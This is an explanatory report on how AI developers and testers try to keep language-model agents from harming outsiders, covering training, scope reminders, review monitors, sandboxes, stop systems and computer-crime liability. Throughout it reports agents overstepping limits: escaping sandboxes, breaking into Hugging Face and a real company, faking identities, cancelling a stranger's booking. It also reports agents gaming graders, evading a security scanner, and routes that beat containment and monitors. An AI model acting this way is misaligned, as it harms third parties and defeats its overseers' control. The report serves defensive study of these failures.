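Broad measures also involve value judgements, since a designer chooses what the state includes and how heavily to weigh each change. A designer could combine a broad penalty for unforeseen damage with specific protection for private data and other people's places. The designer would still have to decide how much weight to give a stolen medical record relative to a broken machine, and random auxiliary goals can't determine that weight.

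## Training and instructing language-model agents to spare outsiders

A designer who uses an impact measure has to decide in advance how much weight to give a harm such as the theft of a medical record. Anthropic leaves most of that weighing to Claude's judgement. Its constitution for Claude, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), lists factors for Claude to consider before doing something that might cause harm, including how likely and severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it would affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether Claude would cause it directly.

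The list covers some losses that the formulas miss, such as a breach of privacy, but it offers little protection once an agent concludes that no real people are involved.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct relies less on the model's estimates. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This protects outsiders only where a rule covers them, and the gym's booking system had no rule against cancelling a stranger's place. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the draft was published, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the code works.

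### Training an agent to stop

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI said it would teach its models early in training about unauthorised access and harm to third parties. It is also extending its use of *alignment reward models*, which penalise unsafe behaviour during reinforcement learning, whatever the task. Its technical report gives no results for these measures.

How well such a reward model works depends on how the runs it catches are scored. In the earlier impossible task, an outside route has a 5% chance of earning a reward of 1. If the reward model catches 90% of attempts to use that route and caught attempts earn nothing, the route is still worth 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, more than the agent gets for staying within scope. If each caught attempt also receives a penalty of 0.01, whether or not it succeeded, the value falls to 0.005 − 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.004, and the agent does better to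 stay within scope.

*Steering RL training* compares similar options on a small open model that had learned to overwrite the function that tested its code. One option penalises the runs that a monitor flags, and the other leaves them out of training. If they are left out, the model learns nothing from the cheating the monitor catches, but it can still learn from the cheating the monitor misses.

Anthropic also trains models on tasks designed to teach them when to give up. Its researchers make an ordinary training task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle, so going outside the environment earns nothing.

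To measure the effect, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider set of these tasks. On the 12 scenarios that provoke biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the copy with the extra tasks scored 2.8, and the released model scored 4.1. This is good evidence that the tasks help, because the released model and the copy with the extra tasks both started from the midway copy. It is less direct evidence about how the model treats outsiders, because an AI grader scored its reasoning in simulations.

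Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early tasks of this kind and one without them. It also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The test results did little to predict what the model would later do on the real internet.

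Anthropic left the tasks out partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. That worry is reasonable if a model can't tell hard tasks from impossible ones. Suppose it solves 30% of the hard tasks when it persists. If 20% of the tasks that look difficult are actually impossible, persisting earns more on average (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) than giving up (0.2). If 30% are impossible, persisting earns 0.21 and giving up earns 0.3, so the model learns to quit tasks it could have solved. Anthropic no longer thinks its tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness.

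### Reminders of scope

Adding an instruction takes much less work than retraining. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from points near the model's harmful actions and inserted an instruction that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns since the reminder | Re-runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
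| No reminder | 0% |

Most of the decline came after a single turn, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions during its run, so one reminder would soon have been many actions in the past.

One remedy is to repeat the reminder after every action, though later reminders would probably be less effective than the first. Two reminders would stop 99% of runs if each stopped 90% of those still going, but a run that ignores the first is probably more likely than average to ignore the second. A model might also learn to disregard a message that it sees 1,900 times. Anthropic's published experiment varied only how recently the model had seen a reminder.

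The timing of permission to quit also mattered. Anthropic's internal research model always gave up if it had this permission when it lost its target. When Anthropic replayed the run from a later point, when the model was debating whether the internet was real, only 40% of re-runs ended within ten turns. An instruction seems to work best before the agent has committed to a plan.

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to state the scope in every prompt and to phrase limits as instructions. An agent that is told "You do not have internet access" and then finds a connection somebody left open may conclude that the internet is fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still apply in that case.

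Some models still break clear instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to use only the specified flaw, and many recognised that they were acting outside the permitted scope.

### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. It compared short, generic instructions, like those it gives research models during testing, with a production setup that used the instructions and *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools) from its products. The product instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and prevent harm. The production setup could reduce the rate of compromise to less than a hundredth of the rate with the generic instructions.

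That is a very large effect for a change that requires no retraining, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs. It writes that the rate "can" drop this far, which may describe the best case. It refers to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The instructions and the harness changed together, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

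A hundredth of the original rate may still be too high. If a model compromised outside systems in half of its runs with the generic instructions, it would do so in up to one run in 200 with the production setup. Among 20,000 agents, that could mean 100 break-ins. In July, only one agent had to find the Hugging Face credentials for others to use them.

OpenAI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's, in which a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns. This is most likely because OpenAI gave its instructions from the start, whereas Anthropic inserted its reminder after Mythos 5 had already begun to go wrong. The two companies also tested different models, and OpenAI's harness may have contributed to the difference.

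### Reviewing actions before they run

Both companies' coding products have a mode in which a second AI model checks risky actions before they run. OpenAI's version, auto-review, examines actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the Hugging Face intrusion, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

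Anthropic tested its equivalent, auto mode, on three of its incidents. It also re-ran a limited number of transcripts to see how the models responded to being blocked.

| Model | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Usual response to a block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Tried similar actions, which auto mode often blocked again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Stopped attacking the real company but kept exploring |
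| Internal research model | 7% | Did not continue the attack |

After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to go ahead. If denials were independent, any three consecutive actions would have about a 29% chance of triggering this question for Mythos 5 and 17% for Opus 4.7, so the user would soon hear about the attack. For the research model, the chance would be about 1 in 2,900. Denials probably cluster, which would make the question more likely, but Anthropic still counts the research model's incident as one that auto mode would not have reliably stopped.

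Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked too much like the legitimate security exercise it had started as. An action that is permitted against one machine can be a crime against another, so a reviewer needs to know which machines are in scope. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors this information.

The filters that block hacking in the companies' public products would also have intervened. OpenAI reports that its filters would have flagged the models' ExploitGym responses as unsafe. Anthropic's filters would have ended all three incidents it tested almost immediately, because the prompts described an offensive security exercise. Even when Anthropic ran the filters on the models' actions alone, the filters flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session.

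The filters detect hacking whoever the target is, which is why both companies switch them off to test hacking ability. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the public internet, when it was doing what the testers wanted, so the flags don't show that the filters can detect harm to outsiders. The filters should make it much harder for a public product to break into a company, but we have little reason to expect them to flag an assistant cancelling a stranger's gym reservation.

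For its own tests, Anthropic has therefore built a separate monitor that checks for attempts to leave the test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic found that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but the company built it in response to them, so they are an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be.

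### How newer Claude models behave

Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag task had no solution in scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. The table compares those results with the share of runs in which each model tried to leave its sandbox during the impossible software tasks.

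| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

On the capture-the-flag task, the share of runs with a severely harmful action fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is progress, but Mythos 5 was an outlier, and the two newer models did no better than several older ones. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement over time. Restraint in one kind of work evidently doesn't guarantee restraint in another, since Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox during the software tasks but took a severely harmful action in a third of the capture-the-flag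 runs.

These percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the AI auditor running the scenarios tried to provoke misconduct. The newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to do serious harm when they reached it.

Anthropic also replayed the moments just before the original attacks with different models in control. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every re-run of the Mythos 5 transcript, about half of the re-runs of the Opus 4.7 transcript, and almost none of the re-runs of the research model's transcript. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining in about 75% to 85% of the re-runs of each transcript. Each re-run lasted one turn and began with another model's actions, so the results don't show what either model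 would have done from the start. Opus 5's results varied so much between transcripts that judging a model by a single scenario could be misleading.

### Scoring the harm separately from the task

Developers also need to know how often agents overstep unprovoked in ordinary work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* provides the most useful benchmark for this, a set of office tasks. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorised. After a run, a program lists every change the agent made, then removes the authorised ones and some routine bookkeeping. Any remaining change counts as a violation, even if the agent achieved the user's goal. The program also records whether the violation was visible outside the user's organisation, as when an agent moves a meeting and sends unrequested invitations to external partners.

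By this measure, 7.6% of all runs had an unauthorised effect that outsiders could see. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each achieved the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 caused an externally visible violation in 4.0% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 10.4%. A developer that measured only task success would have seen almost no difference between them.

Many violations happened because an agent guessed what the user meant. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward an email when two emails match the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks. This makes Anthropic's penalty on unnecessary clarifying questions in Mythos 5's training look risky, because a model might learn to ask fewer necessary ones too.

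The ambiguous tasks also inflate the benchmark's figure of 12.8% for successful runs that included a violation. These tasks have no goal for the program to check, so it automatically counts their runs as successful. Among tasks with a clear request, the figure was 4.1%.

The benchmark measures whether the agent had permission, not how much damage it did. Sending the wrong person a lunch invitation counts the same as sending them a confidential contract. External visibility is also only a rough proxy for harm to bystanders, since a colleague inside the organisation can be a bystander too.

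*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm itself. It gives coding agents tasks that each have a designated harmful outcome, then checks separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it caused the harm. An agent's *safe success rate* is the share of tasks it completes without causing the harm. The paper reports that agents with high task accuracy can still cause substantial harm.

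Some researchers have measured a bystander's loss directly, though not yet with language models. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) used small grid worlds to study whether an assistant that helps one person reduces another's ability to influence what happens. The assistant did so in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending strongly on its objective and capability.

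A developer could also combine the two scores into a single pass-or-fail result. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has agents repair broken software services and fails any repair that goes beyond the permitted scope, even if the service works again. The best setup passed 64.3% of the time. If a developer used this kind of result as a training reward, an agent would receive no reward for a shortcut that the checks detected.

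### Does training remove the tendency or hide it?

Training can penalise only what a grader notices, so an agent can avoid a penalty either by sparing outsiders or by harming them in ways the grader misses. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that adapts its behaviour to what it predicts its grader will reward. During training, versions of several leading models have explicitly reasoned about what the grader would reward. If such a model spares outsiders because it expects a penalty for harming them, it may harm them when it expects no penalty.

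In February 2026, Anthropic was training Mythos Preview with a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model learned to earn that reward by adding excessive disclaimers. The model had also begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) show that a dangerous tendency can be hard to spot. They trained a Claude Opus model on 80 real training environments in which a model could cheat. This model attacked a simulated Hugging Face when no ordinary Claude model did. In another simulation, it was told that the internet was real and that nothing outside the exercise was in scope, but it attacked a third party even after describing the target as real. In a third, it read notes from an agent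 that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons, then launched an attack itself. But it appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving.

That supports half of the objection, since ordinary tests can miss a willingness to attack outsiders, and a developer that relied on them might release a model with that willingness. But Qi and colleagues rewarded cheating and did not penalise it, so their experiment doesn't show that penalties make the tendency harder to detect. The model's motives also weren't well hidden, since its chain of thought showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader.

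The other half has some support from Anthropic's 2025 experiment with a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The researchers then gave it standard safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-style tests, but its misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent, so chat-style tests alone would have missed the problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly trying to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, so that models develop less of a tendency to cheat. The 2025 experiment also found that more varied safety training and *inoculation prompting* worked. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that learning to cheat doesn't also teach it to misbehave in other ways. It is less reassuring for outsiders, because the model still learns to cheat, and the cheating may involve somebody else's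 server.

Developers also try to avoid teaching models to conceal what they are doing. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses during training so that models would have less incentive to evade it. It also tries not to reward or penalise the chain of thought, because a model might learn to write harmless reasoning while acting as before. In spring 2026, however, Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the chain of thought.

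The decline in biased reasoning between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newer models is the company's best evidence that training can do more than hide a problem. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, so it could not have trained the newer models to look good on that test. The improvement must have come from other changes in training, as one would expect if the models' general behaviour had improved. Anthropic has since made its replications of the incidents a standard part of testing before release. If it adjusts its training until models pass them, a good result will be weaker evidence than it was the first time.

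## Designing tasks and environments so that shortcuts stay inside

Training and instructions protect outsiders only if they change what the agent does. The environment can protect them whatever the agent tries, because an agent can't damage a server it can't reach. After an agent in one of its tests tried and failed to deceive a software maintainer, AISI concluded that good containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries.

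### Expected harm and shared weaknesses

For one run of a task, the expected harm to outsiders is:

expected outside harm = chance of an attempt × chance that it gets out × damage if it does

Suppose an agent tries a shortcut outside its environment in 2% of runs, 5% of those attempts get past the barrier, and each successful attempt costs strangers $100,000. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $100 per run, so a developer that launches 10,000 runs should expect to cause $1 million of damage. Halving any of the three numbers halves the total, so a developer that can't make its agents better behaved can still reduce the harm by improving the barrier.

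If the developer adds a second barrier that also stops 95% of attempts, and the two fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The expected harm falls to $5 per run.

Now suppose that both barriers rely on the same software, and that in 4% of attempts the agent finds a flaw in it that opens both. Each barrier still fails in 5% of attempts overall, so in the remaining attempts it must fail about 1.04% of the time, independently of the other. The chance of getting past both is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104², or about 0.0401, and the expected harm is about $80 per run. The second barrier therefore removes about a fifth of the harm, whereas it would remove 95% if all failures were independent.

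OpenAI reports that an agent broke out of its test machine on 9 July and tried to reach the internet, but the company's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the internal package service, which OpenAI had provided partly so that agents would not need to contact outside sites themselves. The service was a weakness because agents had to be able to reach it and it could reach the outside, so one flawed program was enough to get round the network controls.

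Separate runs can share a weakness too. If 10,000 runs produce 200 attempts, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting out, about ten will. If there is instead a single 5% chance that somebody left a connection open across all the runs, the average is still ten, but usually nothing gets out and occasionally all 200 attempts do. Irregular's configuration error was this kind of fault. Such faults are easy to prevent because one check before the first run covers every run.

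The formula is better for comparing designs than for predicting losses. Its three numbers tend to be correlated, because a more capable agent is more likely to get out and can do more damage once it does. They can also change during a test. At OpenAI, for example, each agent that found a way out could leave instructions for the others.

### Giving the agent less reason to leave

The most basic precaution is to check that an agent can solve each task as intended. This would have revealed the unreachable files in OpenAI's spreadsheet task and the faulty prompts in some of AISI's runs. The most direct way to check is to run a known solution in the finished environment, with the same tools and network access the agent will have. Testers also need to repeat this check during the runs, because a target can disappear partway through, as it did for Anthropic's research model.

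Anthropic had tried to clean up its training tasks before the summer's incidents. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, misconfigurations and rewards that a model could get by cheating. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

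A strict check that dropped every ExploitGym task no model has solved would also remove tasks that are solvable but very hard, which a developer needs for measuring its next model. Keeping only the tasks that a human expert has solved would be a reasonable but expensive compromise.

Some impossible tasks will get through any check, so an agent also needs a way to report failure honestly, which the early Claude Opus 4.6 lacked when it tried eight times to abort. If the run is scored, an honest report should earn some credit. In the earlier example, an outside route was worth 0.05 and staying within scope nothing. If an honest report earns 0.1, reporting becomes the better choice on an impossible task, while an agent with a 30% chance of solving a hard task still does better to keep trying. The reward for reporting has to be worth more than the shortcut and less than honest effort, and a designer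 may not know either value precisely.

The prompt should also specify the task's scope, which the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did not. Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Listing what is permitted and ruling out everything else is safer than listing what is forbidden, since AISI's team would have had to foresee the fake identities to forbid them.

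The effect of a reminder can fade within a few turns, so the scope statement may be most useful outside the prompt. The monitor can check the agent's actions against the statement, and network controls can enforce much of it, whether or not the agent still follows it.

Designers should keep answers and scoring code where the agent can't reach them. OpenAI failed to do this, and an agent found the hidden copy of the software library it was supposed to recreate. At Hugging Face, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags, which drawing a new random flag for each run would have prevented. But according to METR, they were mainly looking for clues about the scorer, so keeping it secret helped give them a reason to attack an outsider. If the scorer stayed accurate even when agents knew exactly how it worked, they would have nothing to look for. Such a scorer is feasible for mathematical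 proofs that a computer can check, but much harder to build for most office work.

### Removing outsiders from the agent's surroundings

Fictional names and addresses should not belong to anyone real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its fictional target had the same name. The internet's naming rules reserve some web address endings, such as .test and .example, so that nobody can own a site there. The same care applies to anything an agent could register, such as the missing software package whose name Mythos 5 claimed on PyPI. If the addresses in an exercise are obviously fictional, an agent that reaches a real company's site also has a clearer sign that it has left the exercise.

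Limiting network access gives more protection, since it also covers names that nobody thought to check. It would have prevented all the known break-ins during Irregular's tests, because they depended on a connection that should have been closed. Under Anthropic's rules, a hacking test has no internet access by default, and the only outside connection allowed is to the model itself. Testers have to verify this before every evaluation.

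AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It will now require teams to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, as it had already done for its other evaluations.

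An agent without internet access can use local copies of the software packages, reference works or search results it may still need. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored version of the web. Agents that could use only a stored version could not have filled a chemistry teacher's wiki with messages to one another.

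But OpenAI's package service was also meant to be a safe substitute for the internet. It could still fetch things from outside on request, so it was an indirect connection to the internet. A copy made in advance has no such connection. OpenAI has since removed the service from the environment where its research agents run.

### Stopping a run

When a barrier fails, the damage depends partly on how long the agent keeps running. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the emergency stop had failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable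 models until 1 October while it investigated.

OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects to every research job that runs a model, and that model output also stops if the system goes down. That is the right default, even though a fault in the safety equipment can then halt research. The stop acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program.

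Being able to stop a run in 35 seconds rather than two and a half hours helps only once somebody decides to stop it. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it, so a faster switch would have made no difference. The decision can be automatic in the clearest cases. OpenAI's monitoring now stops a research job when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

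### New rules for testers and developers

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under the new rules. The rules apply to every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic also follows them internally.

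The rules also require testers to have the model test its own sandbox before an evaluation. The model looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Staff supervise closely, and the trial runs without internet access, preferably inside another sandbox. This is sensible because a capable model may find a hole that its testers missed. The trial relies on the model to report what it finds, which is one reason for the extra sandbox.

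Irregular already meant its environment to be sealed, so a commitment from a partner would not have been enough to prevent the earlier break-ins. The requirement to verify the seal before every evaluation is therefore probably the most valuable of the new rules. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

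OpenAI set out its own approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI does not yet think it can rely on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm during research. It therefore trains its frontier (most advanced) models without live internet access and surrounds them with three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the agent may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

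OpenAI also sets teams of its strongest models to attack these barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists their findings, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. It is better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses in its own tests than for a stranger to find them, but they also show that a developer shouldn't assume any one barrier is inescapable, even after months of work on it.

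The September escape is further evidence of this. In August, OpenAI had announced controls meant to prevent a single compromise from opening a route to the internet. A month later, an agent reached the internet through a gap in those defences, and OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers. The company now argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the long-term aim as a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case could naturally include an honest estimate of expected outside harm, though OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI.

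### What isolation costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how isolation has brought great cost and delays to frontier research, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company planned to release. In August, its largest planned training run was on hold and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. These burdens fall on the developer, as they should if the alternative is for strangers to bear the risk.

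The loss of realism is a more serious objection because it can also hurt outsiders. If a sealed test makes a model look less dangerous than it is, a government or developer may release the model with safeguards too weak to stop criminals from using it against third parties.

How much a realistic test needs a live connection depends on what the agent uses the connection for. AISI's agents were meant to use it to download tools, most of which a local store could supply. A live connection matters more when testing whether an agent can deceive a stranger, because a simulated stranger may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. Even then, the tester can recruit people who agree to take part, which costs more but avoids involving outsiders. AISI hopes that finer controls will preserve the realism it needs.

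Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that the real internet was a simulation, and isolation could encourage the same mistake. A model trained entirely on a stored copy of the web would be right to assume, throughout training, that nothing it does there reaches a real person, but it might keep that assumption when it works for the public. No published experiment has tested this for offline training, and the danger of training on the live internet is better established, so isolation still seems the better choice. Developers should nevertheless check for the assumption before connecting such a model to anything real.

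### Agents that have to reach real systems

People can't isolate an agent they use for everyday work, since a booking assistant, for example, has to contact the gym. In the formula, the chance that an attempted shortcut gets out of the environment therefore rises from 5% to nearly 100%. If the agent still attempts a harmful shortcut in 2% of runs, keeping the expected harm at $100 per run requires limiting the damage from each shortcut to about $5,000, one twentieth of the earlier figure.

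OpenAI faces this problem when its own staff start using a new model. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI describes as a large shift in risk. At this stage, the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, filters and monitoring. It also generally requires staff who use its coding agent to have a reviewing model check risky actions.

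Narrow permissions are the nearest substitute for a sandbox. If the assistant's booking tool could have changed only its user's reservations, the assistant could not have removed the other gym member, even though the gym's system allowed it. Read-only access would have kept OpenAI's agents from editing the teacher's wiki, but not from requesting a university's news page tens of thousands of times, so an agent also needs a limit on how often it can contact any one site. An agent's tools can also block further attempts once a site refuses access, which might have kept OpenAI's research agent out of the Medicare portal.

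Limiting an agent's permissions is difficult because people want agents for jobs that nobody has fully specified in advance. A travel assistant that can deal with only three airlines is safer but less useful, and a user who keeps running into limits will probably remove them all. Making permissions expire with the task helps, because a broad permission does less harm if it lasts only an hour.

Where an agent does need the power to change things, it should prefer changes that somebody can reverse. The gym assistant couldn't put the other member back on the waiting list, and checking for this beforehand would have given it a good reason not to remove them. Reversing a change helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and the person affected may not know that anything has happened. Some harms, such as copying a medical record, can't be reversed.

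The agent can ask its user before taking an action that affects another person. The gym user, who wanted the removal reversed, would probably have refused. If the agent asked about every action, the user would soon approve requests without reading them. If an assistant takes 200 actions a day and four of them change something that belongs to somebody else, it should ask about those four.

Confirmation works less well when harm builds up gradually. OpenAI describes a long-running model that deliberately got around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions. A request for confirmation should likewise describe both the agent's next step and the outcome it is working towards.

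The user is also the wrong person to consent on a stranger's behalf, and may well benefit from the shortcut. A less scrupulous gym member would have approved the removal. When the agent can contact the other person, it should ask them instead. An assistant that could only send a request to swap places would have needed the other member's agreement.

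## Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, which had to clean up afterward. The gym member lost a place on a waiting list, which the assistant's user hadn't wanted either. Both losses were as large as if someone had intended them, and the outsiders bear them unless someone else is held responsible.

### What each party controlled

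| Party | In the hacking tests | In the gym case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and the filters that block hacking | Training |
| Evaluator | Prompts, monitoring, and the decision to stop | None involved |
| Builder of the test environment | Network connections, fictional names, whether tasks were solvable | None involved |
| Deploying company | None involved | None; the user ran the assistant himself, on software that Peter Steinberger created |
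| User | None involved | The request, and the assistant's access to his account |
| Owner of a flawed system | Security of Hugging Face's servers and the Modal customer's application | The gym's booking system |

One organisation can have several of these roles. OpenAI ran the test, maintained the environment and trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, so few others could share the blame. In the break-ins during Irregular's tests, the contractor left the connection open and the developers supplied the models that used it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested other companies' models but controlled nearly everything else, including the agents' instructions and internet access.

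The gym owned the flawed booking system, but the person who lost out was one of its members, who controlled nothing at all.

### Cause, blame and liability

Many people can be *causally* responsible for one event. Quartz reports that the intrusion at Hugging Face began with two flaws in the company's data-processing pipeline. That route would have failed without the flaws, so they were among the causes, as were the passwords that strangers had left exposed online.

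*Moral* responsibility usually also requires that the person knew, or could have known, what might happen and was able to do something about it. Hugging Face had no way of knowing about OpenAI's test. OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run two weeks before the intrusion and let the run continue.

Legal responsibility is whatever a court will enforce. A company may owe compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault, and it may behave badly without breaking any law.

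The agent itself is hard to hold responsible. Some of the agents at Hugging Face recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but an agent has no assets to pay damages with, and the law doesn't treat it as a person anyone can sue. Air Canada tried something close to blaming the agent in 2024, when it suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed.

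### Why computer-crime law fits badly

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI. He said the result would read like an indictment that included a confession (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

Criminal liability for hacking under US federal law depends on what the defendant knew or intended. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, codified as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation "knowingly" or, for most of its offences, "intentionally". One offence covers damage caused recklessly, but only if the access itself was intentional. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant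 knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

At Hugging Face, the agents had the knowledge, but no one has shown that the company's staff did. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to its developer. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not rely on a CFAA charge under the current statute. No court has yet decided how to determine intent when a program causes the intrusion, according to the law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

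Schneier asks why OpenAI shouldn't face charges anyway, and how its case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many of its computers. He said he meant no damage. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, and he had written the program to enter other people's machines. OpenAI may have been just as careless, but it did not instruct its agents to do this, so it lacked the intent required to convict Morris.

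The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has the same difficulty. Its basic offence requires a person to cause a computer to do something, intending to secure access that they know is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they too must know that their act is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the Act, and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause such harm.

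The gym user would be even harder to convict, because he asked only whether the assistant could move him up the list and learned of the removal afterwards. An American appeals court ruled on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a CFAA claim against the AI company Perplexity, whose agents had covertly accessed private customer accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling is a poor guide to the Hugging Face case and a somewhat better one to cases involving personal assistants. But a user's permission to use his own account doesn't obviously extend to cancelling a stranger's reservation.

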